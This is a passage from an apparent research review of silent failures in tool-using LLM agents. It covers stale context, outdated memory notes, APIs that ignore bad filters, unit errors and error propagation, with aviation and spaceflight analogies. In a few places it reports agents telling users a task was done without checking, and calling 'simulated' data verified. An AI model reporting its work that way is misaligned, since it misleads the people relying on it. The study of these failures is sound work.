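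Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55 percent, which is unsurprising because the three versions of a conversation then look identical to the model. But even when every message carried the date and time, no model scored above 65 percent. With timestamps, most models called tools more often in general, including when people thought a new call was pointless.

Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models roughly judge elapsed time by the number of messages. If so, the shop's agent might check again after a long chat that took ten minutes, but rely on the old list after a short chat with a four-day pause. Fewer than 4 percent of the Qwen3 models' reasoning texts contained a timestamp, which supports the idea that these models mostly ignored them.

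Telling the models to be aware of the time elapsed had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few others, and training on the human choices greatly improved the scores of the small open models the researchers tried it on. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The score measures agreement with people who were guessing whether the information had changed, so a model could disagree with them and still give a correct answer.

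### Reading again after the world has changed

A tool result in the model's context doesn't change when the thing it describes does. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define the problem formally. If an agent reads a resource R at step i and gets the observation oᵢ, then oᵢ is stale at a later step j when it is still in the context and

oᵢ ≠ readⱼ(R),

where readⱼ(R) is what the agent would get by reading R again at step j. This definition compares the old reading with the present, so it would count a March list as stale after any later correction, even one that left the total alone. It suits questions about how things stand now. In their example, an agent reads that a shop offers free shipping on orders of $100 or more, and someone then lowers the limit to $50. Asked about a $60 order, the agent answers that shipping isn't free.

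To measure how often this happens, the researchers turned 40 general-knowledge questions into small folders of files and put a false fact in each folder. As soon as an agent had read the false fact, the test program restored the true one. An agent that read the file again would see the correction. The table shows how many of the 40 questions each model got right:

| What happened after the agent had read the file | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
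|---|---|---|---|
| The file had been correct all along | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| The file changed and the agent got no notice | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| The agent got a notice that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| The agent had to view the changes before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| The harness corrected or removed the old text in the context | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The notice helped when it led the model to reread the file. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of the 18 runs in which it reread a file after the notice. It was right in 2 of the 8 runs in which it saw the notice and didn't reread, and in 4 of the 14 in which the notice arrived only as it was about to answer. In those runs, the model had been notified that the file had changed but still answered from the old text.

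The harness in the last row links each tool result to the file it came from. When the file changes, the harness updates the old text if the change is small, and otherwise removes it and makes the agent read the file again. The perfect score comes from a favourable test that used local files and one known change per fact, and the harness saw every change because all edits went through one tool. Liu and colleagues note that their system doesn't correct summaries or plans that the agent has already based on the old text. If the shop's agent had written "March refunds: $4,250" in its plan, correcting the list earlier in the context would not change that line.

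Agents also continue with old plans when something changes in their surroundings rather than in a file. *STT-Arena* (2026), a test in which conditions change while the agent works, reports this as a dominant kind of failure. Agents repeated calls with similar inputs, for example along a route that had become blocked, without first checking the current state.

### Old notes

Many agents save notes for later tasks, and searches may favour these notes even after they become outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark overturns an earlier one without mentioning it. For instance, a user who cycles to work later reports a broken leg. When a question asked directly whether the old fact still held, LightMem, a system that stores and searches such notes, ranked the old note first in 88 percent of searches. Even when the search also returned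 the newer note, the system answered wrongly 56 percent of the time. That figure was 99 percent when the question took the old fact for granted, as in a request for a bike maintenance plan.

LightMem ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the study, also struggled with such questions, even with the whole conversation in its context. On the simpler kind of conflict, it recognised the outdated fact 92 percent of the time when asked directly, but only 30 percent of the time when the question assumed the fact was still true.

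If an agent's notes link to their sources, it should easily catch outdated ones, provided it follows the links. Nakayashiki (2026, *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*) gave agents six one-line notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. One note warned against repeating a discount that had lost customers. A newer record had withdrawn the warning, and any agent that looked up the note's source would see both the warning and its withdrawal. In the main run, agents looked up that source in 20 percent of cases, and 77 percent of their decisions followed the outdated warning.

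The agents that looked up the warning's source reached the right decision in 32 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 118 for the rest. They could use the correction once they found it, but most agents chose to check other things. Agents seem to have treated the warning as settled, because when Nakayashiki removed it from the note, they looked up the note's source in 67 percent of cases. In a later experiment, they looked up the warning's source 17 percent of the time when they had two checks and 89 percent when they had four. Real agents may not face such a tight limit, though each check takes time and money.

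Notes about how to use a tool go stale when the tool changes. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a small calendar, task list and mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, priority 4 is the highest in one version of the task list and the lowest in the other. An agent first completed a task on one version and then got a similar task on the same version or the other. The service accepted outdated calls and gave them the same reply as correct ones.

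When the documentation didn't explain what the numbers meant, agents with no earlier task succeeded 63 percent of the time, those with up-to-date experience always succeeded, and those with outdated experience succeeded 23 percent of the time. The outdated group did worst because every agent in it began by repeating the old usage. Even when agents could find full documentation with one search, those with outdated experience succeeded in only 26 to 49 percent of runs, compared with 88 to 100 percent for those without experience. At most 6 percent of the experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid.

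Outdated experience lowered success by 20 to 30 points when agents kept it in notes or saved scripts, and by 53 points when it came from an earlier task in the same conversation. Agents with notes also searched the documentation more often. Still, 60 to 73 percent of the memory files recorded the old usage. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), where the commands for using tools change, memory cut the number of outdated calls per task from 3.67 to 2.05 for Qwen 3.6 27B but raised it from 2.38 to 2.76 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

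In the tests by Xu and colleagues, success depended mostly on whether the agent checked the result of its own action. The services had tools that showed the stored record in plain words such as "Highest". Of 97 runs in which an agent used the old method and then read the stored record, 94 ended with the mistake corrected. Three of the six models never read the record when the documentation was complete, and they told the user that the task was done.

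## Ignored filters, changed fields and mismatched units

The shop's agent can receive a refund list that is complete, current and well formed and still give the wrong total, because the list or the numbers in it don't mean what the agent assumes. At least five changes can cause this:

| What goes wrong | In the shop's case | The agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The server ignores part of the request | It drops the "paid" filter and returns all 240 refunds dated March | $6,000 |
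| A field keeps its name but changes its meaning | `amount` used to hold the refund and now holds the price of the order, $40 on average | $8,000 |
| A field gets a new name or becomes optional | The server omits `amount` from 20 refunds, and the tool's code counts each of them as zero | $4,500 |
| A default changes | The server starts to leave out archived refunds unless a request asks for them, and 40 of the 200 are in the archive | $4,000 |
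| A number is in another unit | The server gives amounts in cents, and the agent reads them as dollars | $500,000 |

Whether these are tool faults depends on the documentation. If the tool's description gives the unit as cents, an agent that reports a result of 500000 as $500,000 has misread a correct result. If the server switched from dollars to cents and nobody updated the description, the agent couldn't have learned of the change from it, and the tool is at fault.

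### Is $6,000 or $500,000 more suspicious?

An agent is probably more likely to question the $500,000 answer, which is wrong by a factor of 100, than the $6,000 answer, which is wrong by a factor of 1.2. Sun and colleagues point out that people use tools with a rough idea of what the result should look like. Someone who multiplies 120 by 131 expects a number above 10,000 that ends in zero, and would distrust 157. In the same way, $500,000 in monthly refunds looks odd for a small shop, while $6,000 looks ordinary. In the code executor tests by Yang and colleagues, agents adopted large errors less often than small ones, but the gap was only 11 points, so agents still often accepted large errors.

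The error that looks less suspicious may be easier to fix. If each record in the list includes its payment status, an agent that looks at the records will see 40 unpaid refunds and can leave them out without another tool call. An agent that doubts the $500,000 needs outside information, such as the tool's documentation or one customer's receipt, to learn that 2500 means $25.

A mistaken currency can cause a smaller error than confusing cents with dollars, and it can be as hard to spot as an ignored filter. Suppose the refunds were €25 each and the agent read them as dollars. It would report $5,000, but if a euro were worth $1.10, the correct total would be $5,500.

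### An audit of 15 public APIs

For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, researchers at Virginia Tech and the biotechnology company Genentech tested whether 15 public APIs, mostly scientific databases, ignore filters. They sent each one a query with no filter, then the same query with the correct filter, then two or three versions with a plausible but wrong filter name. In the gene database of NCBI, a US government centre, the correct filter for human genes is `human[orgn]` in the search text, and one wrong version was `organism=human`. If a wrong name gave exactly the same number of results as no filter, with a success status and no warning, the server had ignored it.

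Ten of the 15 APIs did this for at least one wrong name, and the other five returned an error. The researchers then gave seven open-weight models documentation for nine of those ten APIs with one filter name slightly wrong, and asked them to count records. The last column shows how often the models gave a wrong count.

| API | Count with the wrong filter name | Correct count | Times too large | Wrong answers by agents |
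|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL | 2,921,148 | 4,225 | 691 | 100% |
| UniProtKB | 55,460 | 666 | 83 | 80% |
| arXiv | 186,698 | 2,799 | 67 | 71% |
| NCBI gene | 37,885 | 1,567 | 24 | 86% |
| Europe PMC | 291,095 | 15,436 | 19 | 91% |
| Zenodo | 110,913 | 25,549 | 4 | 100% |
| GitHub search | 55,661 | 17,225 | 3 | Not tested |
| DataCite | 609,191 | 216,660 | 3 | 97% |
| GBIF | 31,660 | 11,681 | 3 | 94% |
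| iNaturalist | 18,185 | 11,212 | 2 | 89% |

The seven models gave a wrong count in 89.8 percent of these runs, but a correct count in 92.1 percent of runs with the correct documentation. Three GPT-5.6 models were always right with the correct documentation but wrong in 57.8 percent of runs with the faulty version.

Larger errors did not clearly make the agents more careful. They were wrong every time on ChEMBL, a database of chemical compounds, where the probe had found the largest inflation. The comparison is rough, because the agents answered only five questions per API and the inflation may have differed between questions. Still, a model has little basis for estimating how many ChEMBL records should match a given condition, so it may accept a count of 2.9 million as readily as 4,225. An agent could accept the $500,000 for the same reason, because the owner's question doesn't say what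 the shop sells.

The researchers tested two other mistakes on 14 of the APIs, leaving out Semantic Scholar because it limited how many requests they could send. When they asked for more records per page than an API allows, six APIs returned fewer than requested with a success status and no error, six rejected the request, and two returned the larger page. When they put a typo in the value of a valid filter, such as a bad year or date, three APIs ignored the filter. The resulting counts were 19 to 40 times too large on Europe PMC but only 1.1 to 1.5 times too large on iNaturalist, which is similar to the error in the shop's $6,000 figure.

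Of the 15 APIs, 11 had at least one silent fault. The eleventh was ClinicalTrials.gov, which rejected wrong filter names but cut pages short without an error. The short pages are the weakest part of this count, because an agent could sometimes have detected them. ChEMBL and DataCite both cut pages short but include the total number of matches in their replies. The total comes after the list of records, though, so a harness that cuts off the end of a long reply would remove it.

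The audit shows that many APIs respond to mistaken requests without indicating a problem. It doesn't show how often agents make such mistakes. It also covered fifteen services, most of them free databases for scientists, which can't represent the commercial systems a shop would use.

### Why some mistakes cause an error and others don't

A server can reject a bad request only if some program checks it against a rule. In *SilentProbe*, Li and colleagues tested how much this matters by sending 219 altered requests to commercial services from 27 vendors. The alterations included replacing a valid value with a synonym, a different format or an out-of-range number. They then excluded the requests that the server still understood correctly.

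When the published schema contained a rule that software could check, such as a list of allowed values, all 111 bad requests produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a sentence of the description, 44 of 61 bad requests failed silently. The researchers reached all the vendors through a gateway that checked each request against the schema. The gateway stopped 110 of the 111, so the results don't show that the vendors would have rejected them.

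The gateway's errors were also more useful than the vendors' own. All of them named the faulty parameter and listed its allowed values, so an agent could correct its request, while all 14 vendor errors read only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

Li and colleagues found a checkable rule of this kind for only 15.2 percent of the 721,320 parameters they examined in 2,501 public API descriptions. Some of the others, such as free-text search fields, need no rule. But a server may not even check whether a parameter exists. When the researchers added a nonexistent parameter to requests to five services, four ignored it and one rejected it.

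Suppose the shop's server renames its `status` filter to `payment_status`, and the tool keeps sending the old name. A strict server returns an error, which Kraishan's agents usually noticed, but a lenient one ignores the old name and returns all 240 refunds.

The tool's code, not the server, has to detect changes to the reply. If the server renames `amount`, code that requires the field will stop with an error, but code that fills in zero when the field is missing will report refunds of $0. A schema for the reply can catch a missing required field, but not a field that now holds the order price instead of the refund, or cents instead of dollars.

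In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 60 documented changes of this kind in Python, Node.js and the SQLite database, and built 73 tasks around them. Some of the changes raise an error, as when a program calls a function that has been removed. Others change a program's behavior without raising an error. Python's `sum()` became more accurate, so its results stopped matching totals that a business had stored earlier. In Node.js, a default buffer size grew eightfold, which changed how programs split up their uploads.

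Chen and colleagues then studied repairs to programs that such changes had affected. For each task, they assembled a set of possible repairs and used hidden tests to identify the wrong ones. A check on typical inputs let through 41 percent of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, which they wrote from the release note for the change, cut this to 6.5 percent. These shares depend on which repairs are in the set, and the extra input was less effective against some programs that models wrote themselves. Among the few wrong programs by GPT-5.6 Luna that ran without errors, it cut the share let through from 71 to 48 percent.

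A repaired `list_refunds` that ignores the payment status could also pass a weak check if the programmer tested it only on a month with no unpaid refunds.

A filter can also fail inside the agent's own software. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a component that looked for a configuration file in three places, but the file had been installed elsewhere. The component then ran without a filter for five days and recorded this in a log that nobody read. The tests had all passed because the programmers had set up the test files on the same wrong assumption about the file's location.

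### When the description is out of date

None of these studies measures how often web APIs change in ways that break the programs using them. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research which found that new releases of software libraries often break programs even when the rules for version numbers forbid it, but libraries aren't web services. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) examines 11 entries from the official change logs of the payment company Stripe and the note-taking service Notion. Six entries changed documentation, examples or parameters, three added or merged neighbouring tools, and two were larger restructurings. Because the entries were hand-picked, they can show that such changes happen but not how often.

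The main part of their study measured how interface changes affect a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 tasks that each required one tool call. Each change kept the tool's function the same:

| Change | Tasks solved before | Tasks solved after |
|---|---|---|
| Old examples in the description | 228 | 224 |
| Renamed parameters | 230 | 228 |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 227 | 213 |

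The first two differences are small enough to be chance. Most of the new mistakes also broke the schema. When all the changes were made at once, 20 of the model's 22 new failures on tasks it had previously solved were invalid or incomplete calls that a validator could detect. In a harder set of 200 tasks, all 45 new failures were of this kind.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that 89.8 percent of agents' answers were wrong when the documentation for public APIs had one wrong filter name. The difference is probably due to what else the agents could see. Chattopadhyay and colleagues left the current schema next to the outdated examples, so the model could find the right name, and a program could check the call. In the API study, the faulty documentation was the agents' main guide to the filters, and the servers did not reject the wrong name.

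Wrong information about a filter's values can do as much harm. The SilentGuard researchers gave agents a real date filter for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, but documented its format as day/month/year. The server ignored dates in that format. The seven models gave a wrong count in 97.1 percent of runs and never gave the right one. With correct documentation, they were right in 88.6 percent of runs. A check on parameter names would not have caught the error, because the name was valid.

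Documentation can also mislead by leaving out accepted values. In one service tested by Li and colleagues, the description of a filter for a person's department gave only one of at least 17 accepted terms, "executive", as an example. All 88 requests that the twelve models made with that filter used a term the service didn't recognise. When the researchers put the accepted terms into the schema, none of 89 requests used an unrecognised term. Another service described a car's condition as "used or new", although it also accepted "cpo", for certified pre-owned. When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models requested used cars in all 23 attempts. The service correctly returned a plausible list of used cars, but the user had asked for something narrower.

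Correcting a tool's documentation does not correct an agent's own notes about it. Few systems record which version of a tool these notes describe, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store information.

### A number in the wrong unit

Few tests cover how agents handle unit errors, and the closest ones don't use tool results. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly finished solutions to problems and changed the units in the intermediate steps. Accuracy fell by about 9 percent on average, though part of the drop may come from correct answers in a different unit, because many of the problems didn't specify one. Models often carried unit errors through to the end without comment, but were more likely to check arithmetic errors. Some models caught the unit errors, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which noticed that a solution gave 10,800 seconds where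 the problem called for minutes and corrected it to 180. *Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, instead includes a task on tool inputs, in which a model must convert a user's pounds into the kilograms that a tool expects.

A well-documented unit mismatch between two programs, neither of them a language model, affected NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which launched on 11 December 1998 and cost $125 million according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. The spacecraft used spinning flywheels to keep its orientation. Sunlight pushed unevenly on its lopsided solar panel, so the wheels kept gaining momentum, and the spacecraft regularly fired small thrusters to shed it. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path, and the navigators needed to know by how much.

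A program on the ground calculated the push from each firing and wrote it to a file, and the navigation software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) read that file. The push is an impulse, meaning force multiplied by time. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the specification for the file required newton-seconds, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so

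10 pound-seconds = 10 × 4.45 = 44.5 newton-seconds.

For a push of that size, the file would contain the number 10, which the navigation software would read as 10 newton-seconds. The software therefore underestimated the effect of every firing by a factor of 4.45. The spacecraft fired its thrusters for this purpose 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, which increased the total error.

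For the first four months of the flight, the navigators couldn't use the files because they had formatting errors and wrong data about the spacecraft's orientation. The navigators estimated the pushes themselves, using emails from the contractor, Lockheed Martin, about when the thrusters fired. By April 1999, the team had fixed the format, and the navigators began to use the files, although the unit was still wrong.

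Within a week, they could see that the files underestimated the pushes, but they didn't find out why. Their speed measurements showed only movement along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and the thrust acted mostly at right angles to that line. They also discussed the discrepancies informally and by email instead of reporting them through the project's formal system.

On 15 September, the spacecraft made a planned course correction that should have made its closest approach to Mars 226 kilometres. Over the following week, the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The orbiter could survive down to about 80. The team discussed an emergency correction but hadn't prepared for one. The orbiter disappeared behind Mars on 23 September and never made contact again. Six days later, engineers found the factor of 4.45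 and, using corrected values, calculated that the closest approach had been 57 kilometres.

JPL's director, Edward Stone, said in *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss* that "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error has had major implications." The investigation board found that several checks could have caught the error. The programmers and testers had not properly used the specification that required metric units, and nobody appeared to have tested the program from its input through to the navigation results. NASA (2009) later concluded in a safety message that verification had failed to confirm that the software met its requirements.

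The spacecraft's onboard software correctly calculated the speed change from each firing in metric units and sent the results to Earth. The navigators didn't learn that these data existed until long after launch. According to the board, comparing them with the tracking data early on might have uncovered the error.

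## How one wrong value spreads through a run

The unit error on the Mars Climate Orbiter caused harm through later calculations, since each new estimate of the spacecraft's path included the wrong thruster data. A wrong tool result can spread through an agent's work in a similar way, because it stays in the context and any later step can build on it.

### From one month to a yearly forecast

Suppose the shop's agent receives the short list and concludes that March refunds came to $2,500. The owner then asks for a yearly forecast and some advice. The wrong figure can now spread along five routes:

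| Route | What the agent does | With $2,500 | With the correct $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the next call | Asks a tool how long a $15,000 reserve will cover refunds at this monthly rate | 6 months | 3 months |
| Into a calculation | Multiplies the March total by 12 | $30,000 a year | $60,000 a year |
| Into a choice between plans | Considers packaging that costs $20,000 a year and would halve refunds | Rejects it, because it would save $15,000 | Recommends it, because it would save $30,000 |
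| Into notes | Saves a line for later sessions | "Refunds: about $2,500 a month" | "Refunds: about $5,000 a month" |
| Into a write | Enters the forecast in the shop's budget | $30,000 | $60,000 |

The tool in the first row does its arithmetic correctly, but on the wrong amount. In the second row, the forecast is half of what it should be, like the March total, but the shortfall has grown from $2,500 to $30,000. When the agent chooses between plans, the error can lead to a bad decision, or it can stay hidden because the choice is the same either way. For example, if the packaging cost $10,000, the agent would recommend it with either figure.

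The budget then seems to confirm the March total. Someone who doubts that total might divide the $30,000 budget by 12 and get exactly $2,500. The figures agree only because the agent calculated the budget from the March total, so the budget doesn't meet the requirement in *SSCBench* that counterevidence be independent. The budget can also make correct data look wrong. If the shop pays $5,000 in refunds in April and the tool returns the full list, the April total will be double the budgeted amount, and the agent may treat the correct figure as the mistake.

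### Into the next tool call

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents pass a bad value on to another tool. Its 327 simulated retail tasks each need at least five different tool calls. The agents had to search for suitable tools among 1,665 and use the output of one as the input of the next. In some runs, the researchers replaced tools the agent needed, but always left at least one working way to finish. Some replacements returned an explicit error, some silently returned a wrong value, and some did a related but different job.

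The researchers analysed what four models did after calling a replacement. When the replacement failed silently, the agents used the value it returned as an input to a later call in 42.2 percent of cases. The rate was 55.9 percent for GPT-5.4 and 75.5 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. When the replacement gave an explicit error, the rate was zero for every model.

The zero is partly a result of how the comparison was set up, since nobody would enter "endpoint unavailable" as an order number. Even after explicit errors, some agents went on to search for tools that would use the output they had failed to get. The 42.2 percent might have been higher if the silent errors had been believable. In the paper's example, a refund's status is replaced with "tuna", which gives an agent more reason to stop than a total of $2,500 does.

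The test environment tracked the source of each value and rejected calls that used a value from an unreliable tool. An ordinary server has no such record, so it would accept either $2,500 or $5,000.

Silent failures lowered accuracy more than explicit errors or misleading tools did for all four models. In failed runs with replaced tools, GPT-5.4 responded that it couldn't determine the answer 80.6 percent of the time, while Llama gave a wrong value in 71.7 percent of its failures and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 65.9 percent.

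Gurram's swapped inputs isolate the effect of one wrong value on the final answer. The swap looks the same as a silent tool fault to an agent that receives the wrong city's weather. The 22-point rise in the error rate reported earlier, from 52.4 to 74.5 percent, is an average over all 1,085 pairs of runs, including some in which the swap could have no effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash called no tool in 165 of its 175 runs with a swap, and it was wrong about 95 percent of the time with or without the swap.

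In 376 pairs, the run with the swap made at least one tool call and none of its calls failed validation. The swap raised the error rate in those pairs from 26.3 to 71.0 percent, and agents failed 186 of the 277 tasks they had solved without it. This comparison is less reliable than the one over all pairs because Gurram selected the group by what happened after the swap. When the swapped call ran without errors, the swapped value appeared in only 22.1 percent of answers, so a user who read the wrong temperature would often have seen no mention of the wrong city.

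Earlier versions of the paper put the probability that an error would propagate at about 0.62. Gurram withdrew that figure after reading the scoring code. The score had mostly flagged runs where the agent's own malformed calls had failed, so the swapped value had usually never reached a tool.

### Into notes and records

An agent's context is usually lost when a run ends, but its notes remain. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes reusing an error from reproducing it. The shop's agent reuses the error if it repeats "March refunds: $2,500" from its notes, and reproduces it if it writes a new rule based on that figure, such as "refunds run at about $2,500 a month". Deleting the March note would not remove the rule. *KEEPER* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that repeatedly rewrite their notes. Each new version can carry over false claims along with true ones.

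In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers distorted records in an agent's memory across 20 test scenes. This raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 80 percent of the distortions were still in memory at the end. Of the wrong answers, 97 percent cited the distorted record, so citing a source did not protect against the error. A model asked to diagnose the errors found nothing wrong in two-thirds of these cases. Even with feedback, it mostly attributed the errors to the answering step, because the record appeared to support the answer.

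*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar chains in 100 real sessions with coding agents. A model marked 60 cases in which an agent seemed to act on an earlier fact despite evidence that it no longer applied. The researchers checked the messages the model cited and kept 40 cases, which they still call candidates.

They also give a test for whether a stored record influences an action, which is to change or remove that record, keep everything else the same, and see whether the agent proposes something different. For the shop, that would mean replacing $30,000 with $60,000 in the notes and asking about the packaging again. If the advice changes, the decision depended on the forecast.

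Peng and colleagues' coding agent acted correctly in 38.7 percent of 150 test cases when its memory contained a corrupted record. In one example, an outdated record lists a branch (a separate line of work on the code) as unprotected, and the agent tries to overwrite the branch's history, which the project forbids. A safeguard could block that action, but the false record would remain in memory for the next task.

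When the agent writes to an external system, the error spreads beyond the agent. *TRAP* (2026), which studies tool results delivered to the wrong task, divides this process into four stages: the result reaches the agent, the agent produces a wrong action, the software that runs the action accepts it, and the external record ends up wrong. The error can stop before the last stage if the agent distrusts the result or the software rejects the action. In the shop's case, the budget tool is unlikely to reject $30,000 because it is a valid amount.

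If an agent writes a wrong value to the budget, a later lookup would return the same value and seem to confirm it. This error can be harder to discover than a write that a tool reported but never made, because a lookup would show that the entry was missing. An agent can thus accidentally create the kind of undiscoverable fault that He and colleagues built on purpose.

### Ten steps in a simple model

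A small model shows how the length of a run affects the outcome. At each step after the fault, let the agent use the wrong value with probability u and expose the error with probability d. Assume that the two are independent, that they stay the same at every step, and that exposing the error always corrects it. After n steps, the chance that some step has used the wrong value and no step has exposed the error is

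(1 − d)ⁿ × [1 − (1 − u)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance that the error has escaped exposure at every step, and the second is the chance of at least one use. If u is 40 percent and d is 5 percent, then after ten steps the factors are 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60 and 1 − 0.6¹⁰ = 0.99, so the error is in use and uncorrected in about 60 percent of runs. The table keeps u at 40 percent and varies d:

| Steps since the fault | d = 0 | d = 5% | d = 20% |
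|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 38% | 32% |
| 2 | 64% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 | 78% | 67% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 71% | 30% |
| 10 | 99% | 60% | 11% |

If nothing can expose the error, it will almost certainly spread. If each step has a small chance of exposing it, the risk rises at first as the run gets longer, because the agent has more occasions to use the value, and later falls as the chances of exposure add up. A longer run can therefore end better than a short one if its later steps can reveal the error.

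The 11 percent in the last column understates the risk, because an agent can use the wrong value before the error is exposed. When d is 20 percent, each step has a 32 percent chance of using the value without exposing the error (0.8 × 0.4) and a 20 percent chance of exposing it. The agent therefore uses the value first in about 62 percent of runs (0.32 ÷ 0.52). If that first use was an email to the owner or an entry in the budget, correcting the March total later will not undo it.

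The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. The chance of exposure probably changes during a run. It may fall once the forecast is in the budget and seems to support the March total, or rise when the April refunds arrive. The model also follows a single value, but the shop's error soon exists in several places, and correcting one leaves the others wrong. It treats all uses of the value alike, although some, such as a decision about the $10,000 packaging, do no harm. An agent may also see evidence of an error and not act on it.

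Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use a more elaborate model to study total distortion over a series of tool calls. They prove that in their model it grows in proportion to the number of calls, not exponentially, and conclude that going back to the sources about every nine steps keeps it under control. In the simple model, with no chance of exposure, the expected number of steps that use the wrong value also grows in proportion to the length of the run. It is u × n, or four in ten steps. But the harm can grow less evenly, as when a single multiplication by 12 turned a $2,500 shortfall into one of $30,000.

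### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Few studies have measured how often evidence against an error appears during a run and what agents do with it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs that other researchers had released. Most of the runs came from teams of agents that used web searches and code to answer difficult questions. Anthropic's language model Claude read the log of each run and filled in a form recording where the first fault that led to the failure entered, how it spread, and whether anything in the log contradicted it.

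In the runs with numbered steps, the median fault entered 18 percent of the way through, and the failure appeared after another 67 percent of the run. Across all 95 runs, the error passed through a median of five recorded links. It commonly began as a belief in one agent's plan, which that agent sent to another, and an action followed from it. *RITE* also found that early errors did more harm. But the early positions in this study partly reflect the instructions, which asked Claude for the earliest fault that contributed to the failure. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude chose the same step in 40, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11.

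In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. When agents responded to a problem, they typically changed their next action but kept the false belief.

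The model assumes that an agent corrects an error once evidence exposes it. Suppose evidence appears at 20 percent of steps, but the agent acts on it only one time in ten. The effective value of d is then 2 percent, and the chance that the error is still in use and uncorrected after ten steps rises from 11 to 81 percent. One in ten is probably too low, because the collections contained only failed runs. An agent that noticed the evidence and repaired its error would often have succeeded, so its run would not have been included.

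The study is better evidence about how errors spread than about silent tool faults as a cause. Claude attributed 40 of the 95 failures to wrong decisions and 25 to invented facts or results, but only 8 to tools, interfaces or outside systems. People have not yet checked these annotations. The sample consisted of the runs the researchers could process within their budget, so it was not random.

A plain text search, without annotation, found a different source of wrong answers. In 25 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the work, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. All 25 runs were originally labeled as an agent's error.

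### Eight weeks of one production system

Those runs were tests that ended after a limited number of steps. In a system that runs every day, an error can keep affecting output for weeks. Wei Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* describes 22 incidents between April and June 2026 in a personal-assistant agent with about 40 scheduled jobs. In each incident, something was failing for between 13 hours and 60 days while every automated indicator looked normal.

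In one incident, a malformed character in text from the web cut short a request to a language model, and the server returned an HTTP 400 error. This fault was explicit, but the program that logged it wrote the message to the same output that the next step read as data. In that step, a model looked for patterns across signals from about 290 notes, some of which had been replaced by error messages. It wrote a confident analysis of an invented "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user in a routine digest. The most important fix was a small change that sent log messages to a separate output.

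Errors also spread through stored text and files in Wu's system. In one case, the system saved an alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to change the computer's security settings. In another case, the agent wrote "task complete" in a file that the surrounding software treated as a control file. For the next 13 hours, the agent answered every message with a code word, which the software removed, so the user received nothing.

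In the 60-day incident, a backup was failing because the operating system was blocking its access to the disk. The same block affected the diagnostic tools that should have revealed the problem. They returned empty output, which the investigation recorded as normal.

A person reading the system's output discovered roughly 70 percent of the silent failures, even though the system had 4,286 unit tests (small automated checks of the code) and 827 other checks. Unit tests discovered almost none, largely by definition, because a problem they caught never became a silent incident. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing audit could not have fully caught any of them in advance. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of them.

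A single operator's record is good evidence that such chains occur outside the laboratory, and it can show how each link led to the next. Unlike a fault-injection test, it can also show how long a failure lasts when nobody planted it. Its percentages describe one system and may not hold elsewhere. Wu reads the output unusually closely, so people may discover a smaller share of the failures in other systems. Wu and Claude, which helped build the system and draft the paper, classified the incidents themselves, with no independent check. The record also contains only failures that somebody eventually found, so the ones that went unnoticed longest may be missing.

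## Control systems that acted on faulty sensor readings

A control system reads sensors and acts on the readings, often many times a second, without waiting for a person. If a sensor sends a wrong value marked as valid, the control system is in much the same position as an agent with a short refund list. Accident investigators can often reconstruct a silent fault in more detail than Wu could, because an airliner's flight recorder logs both the sensor readings and the aircraft's response.

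### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Schiphol airport in Amsterdam. Its autothrottle, which sets engine power, took the plane's height above the ground from the left of two radio altimeters and switched to the right one only if the left system registered an error. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and marked the reading as correct, so the autothrottle kept using it.

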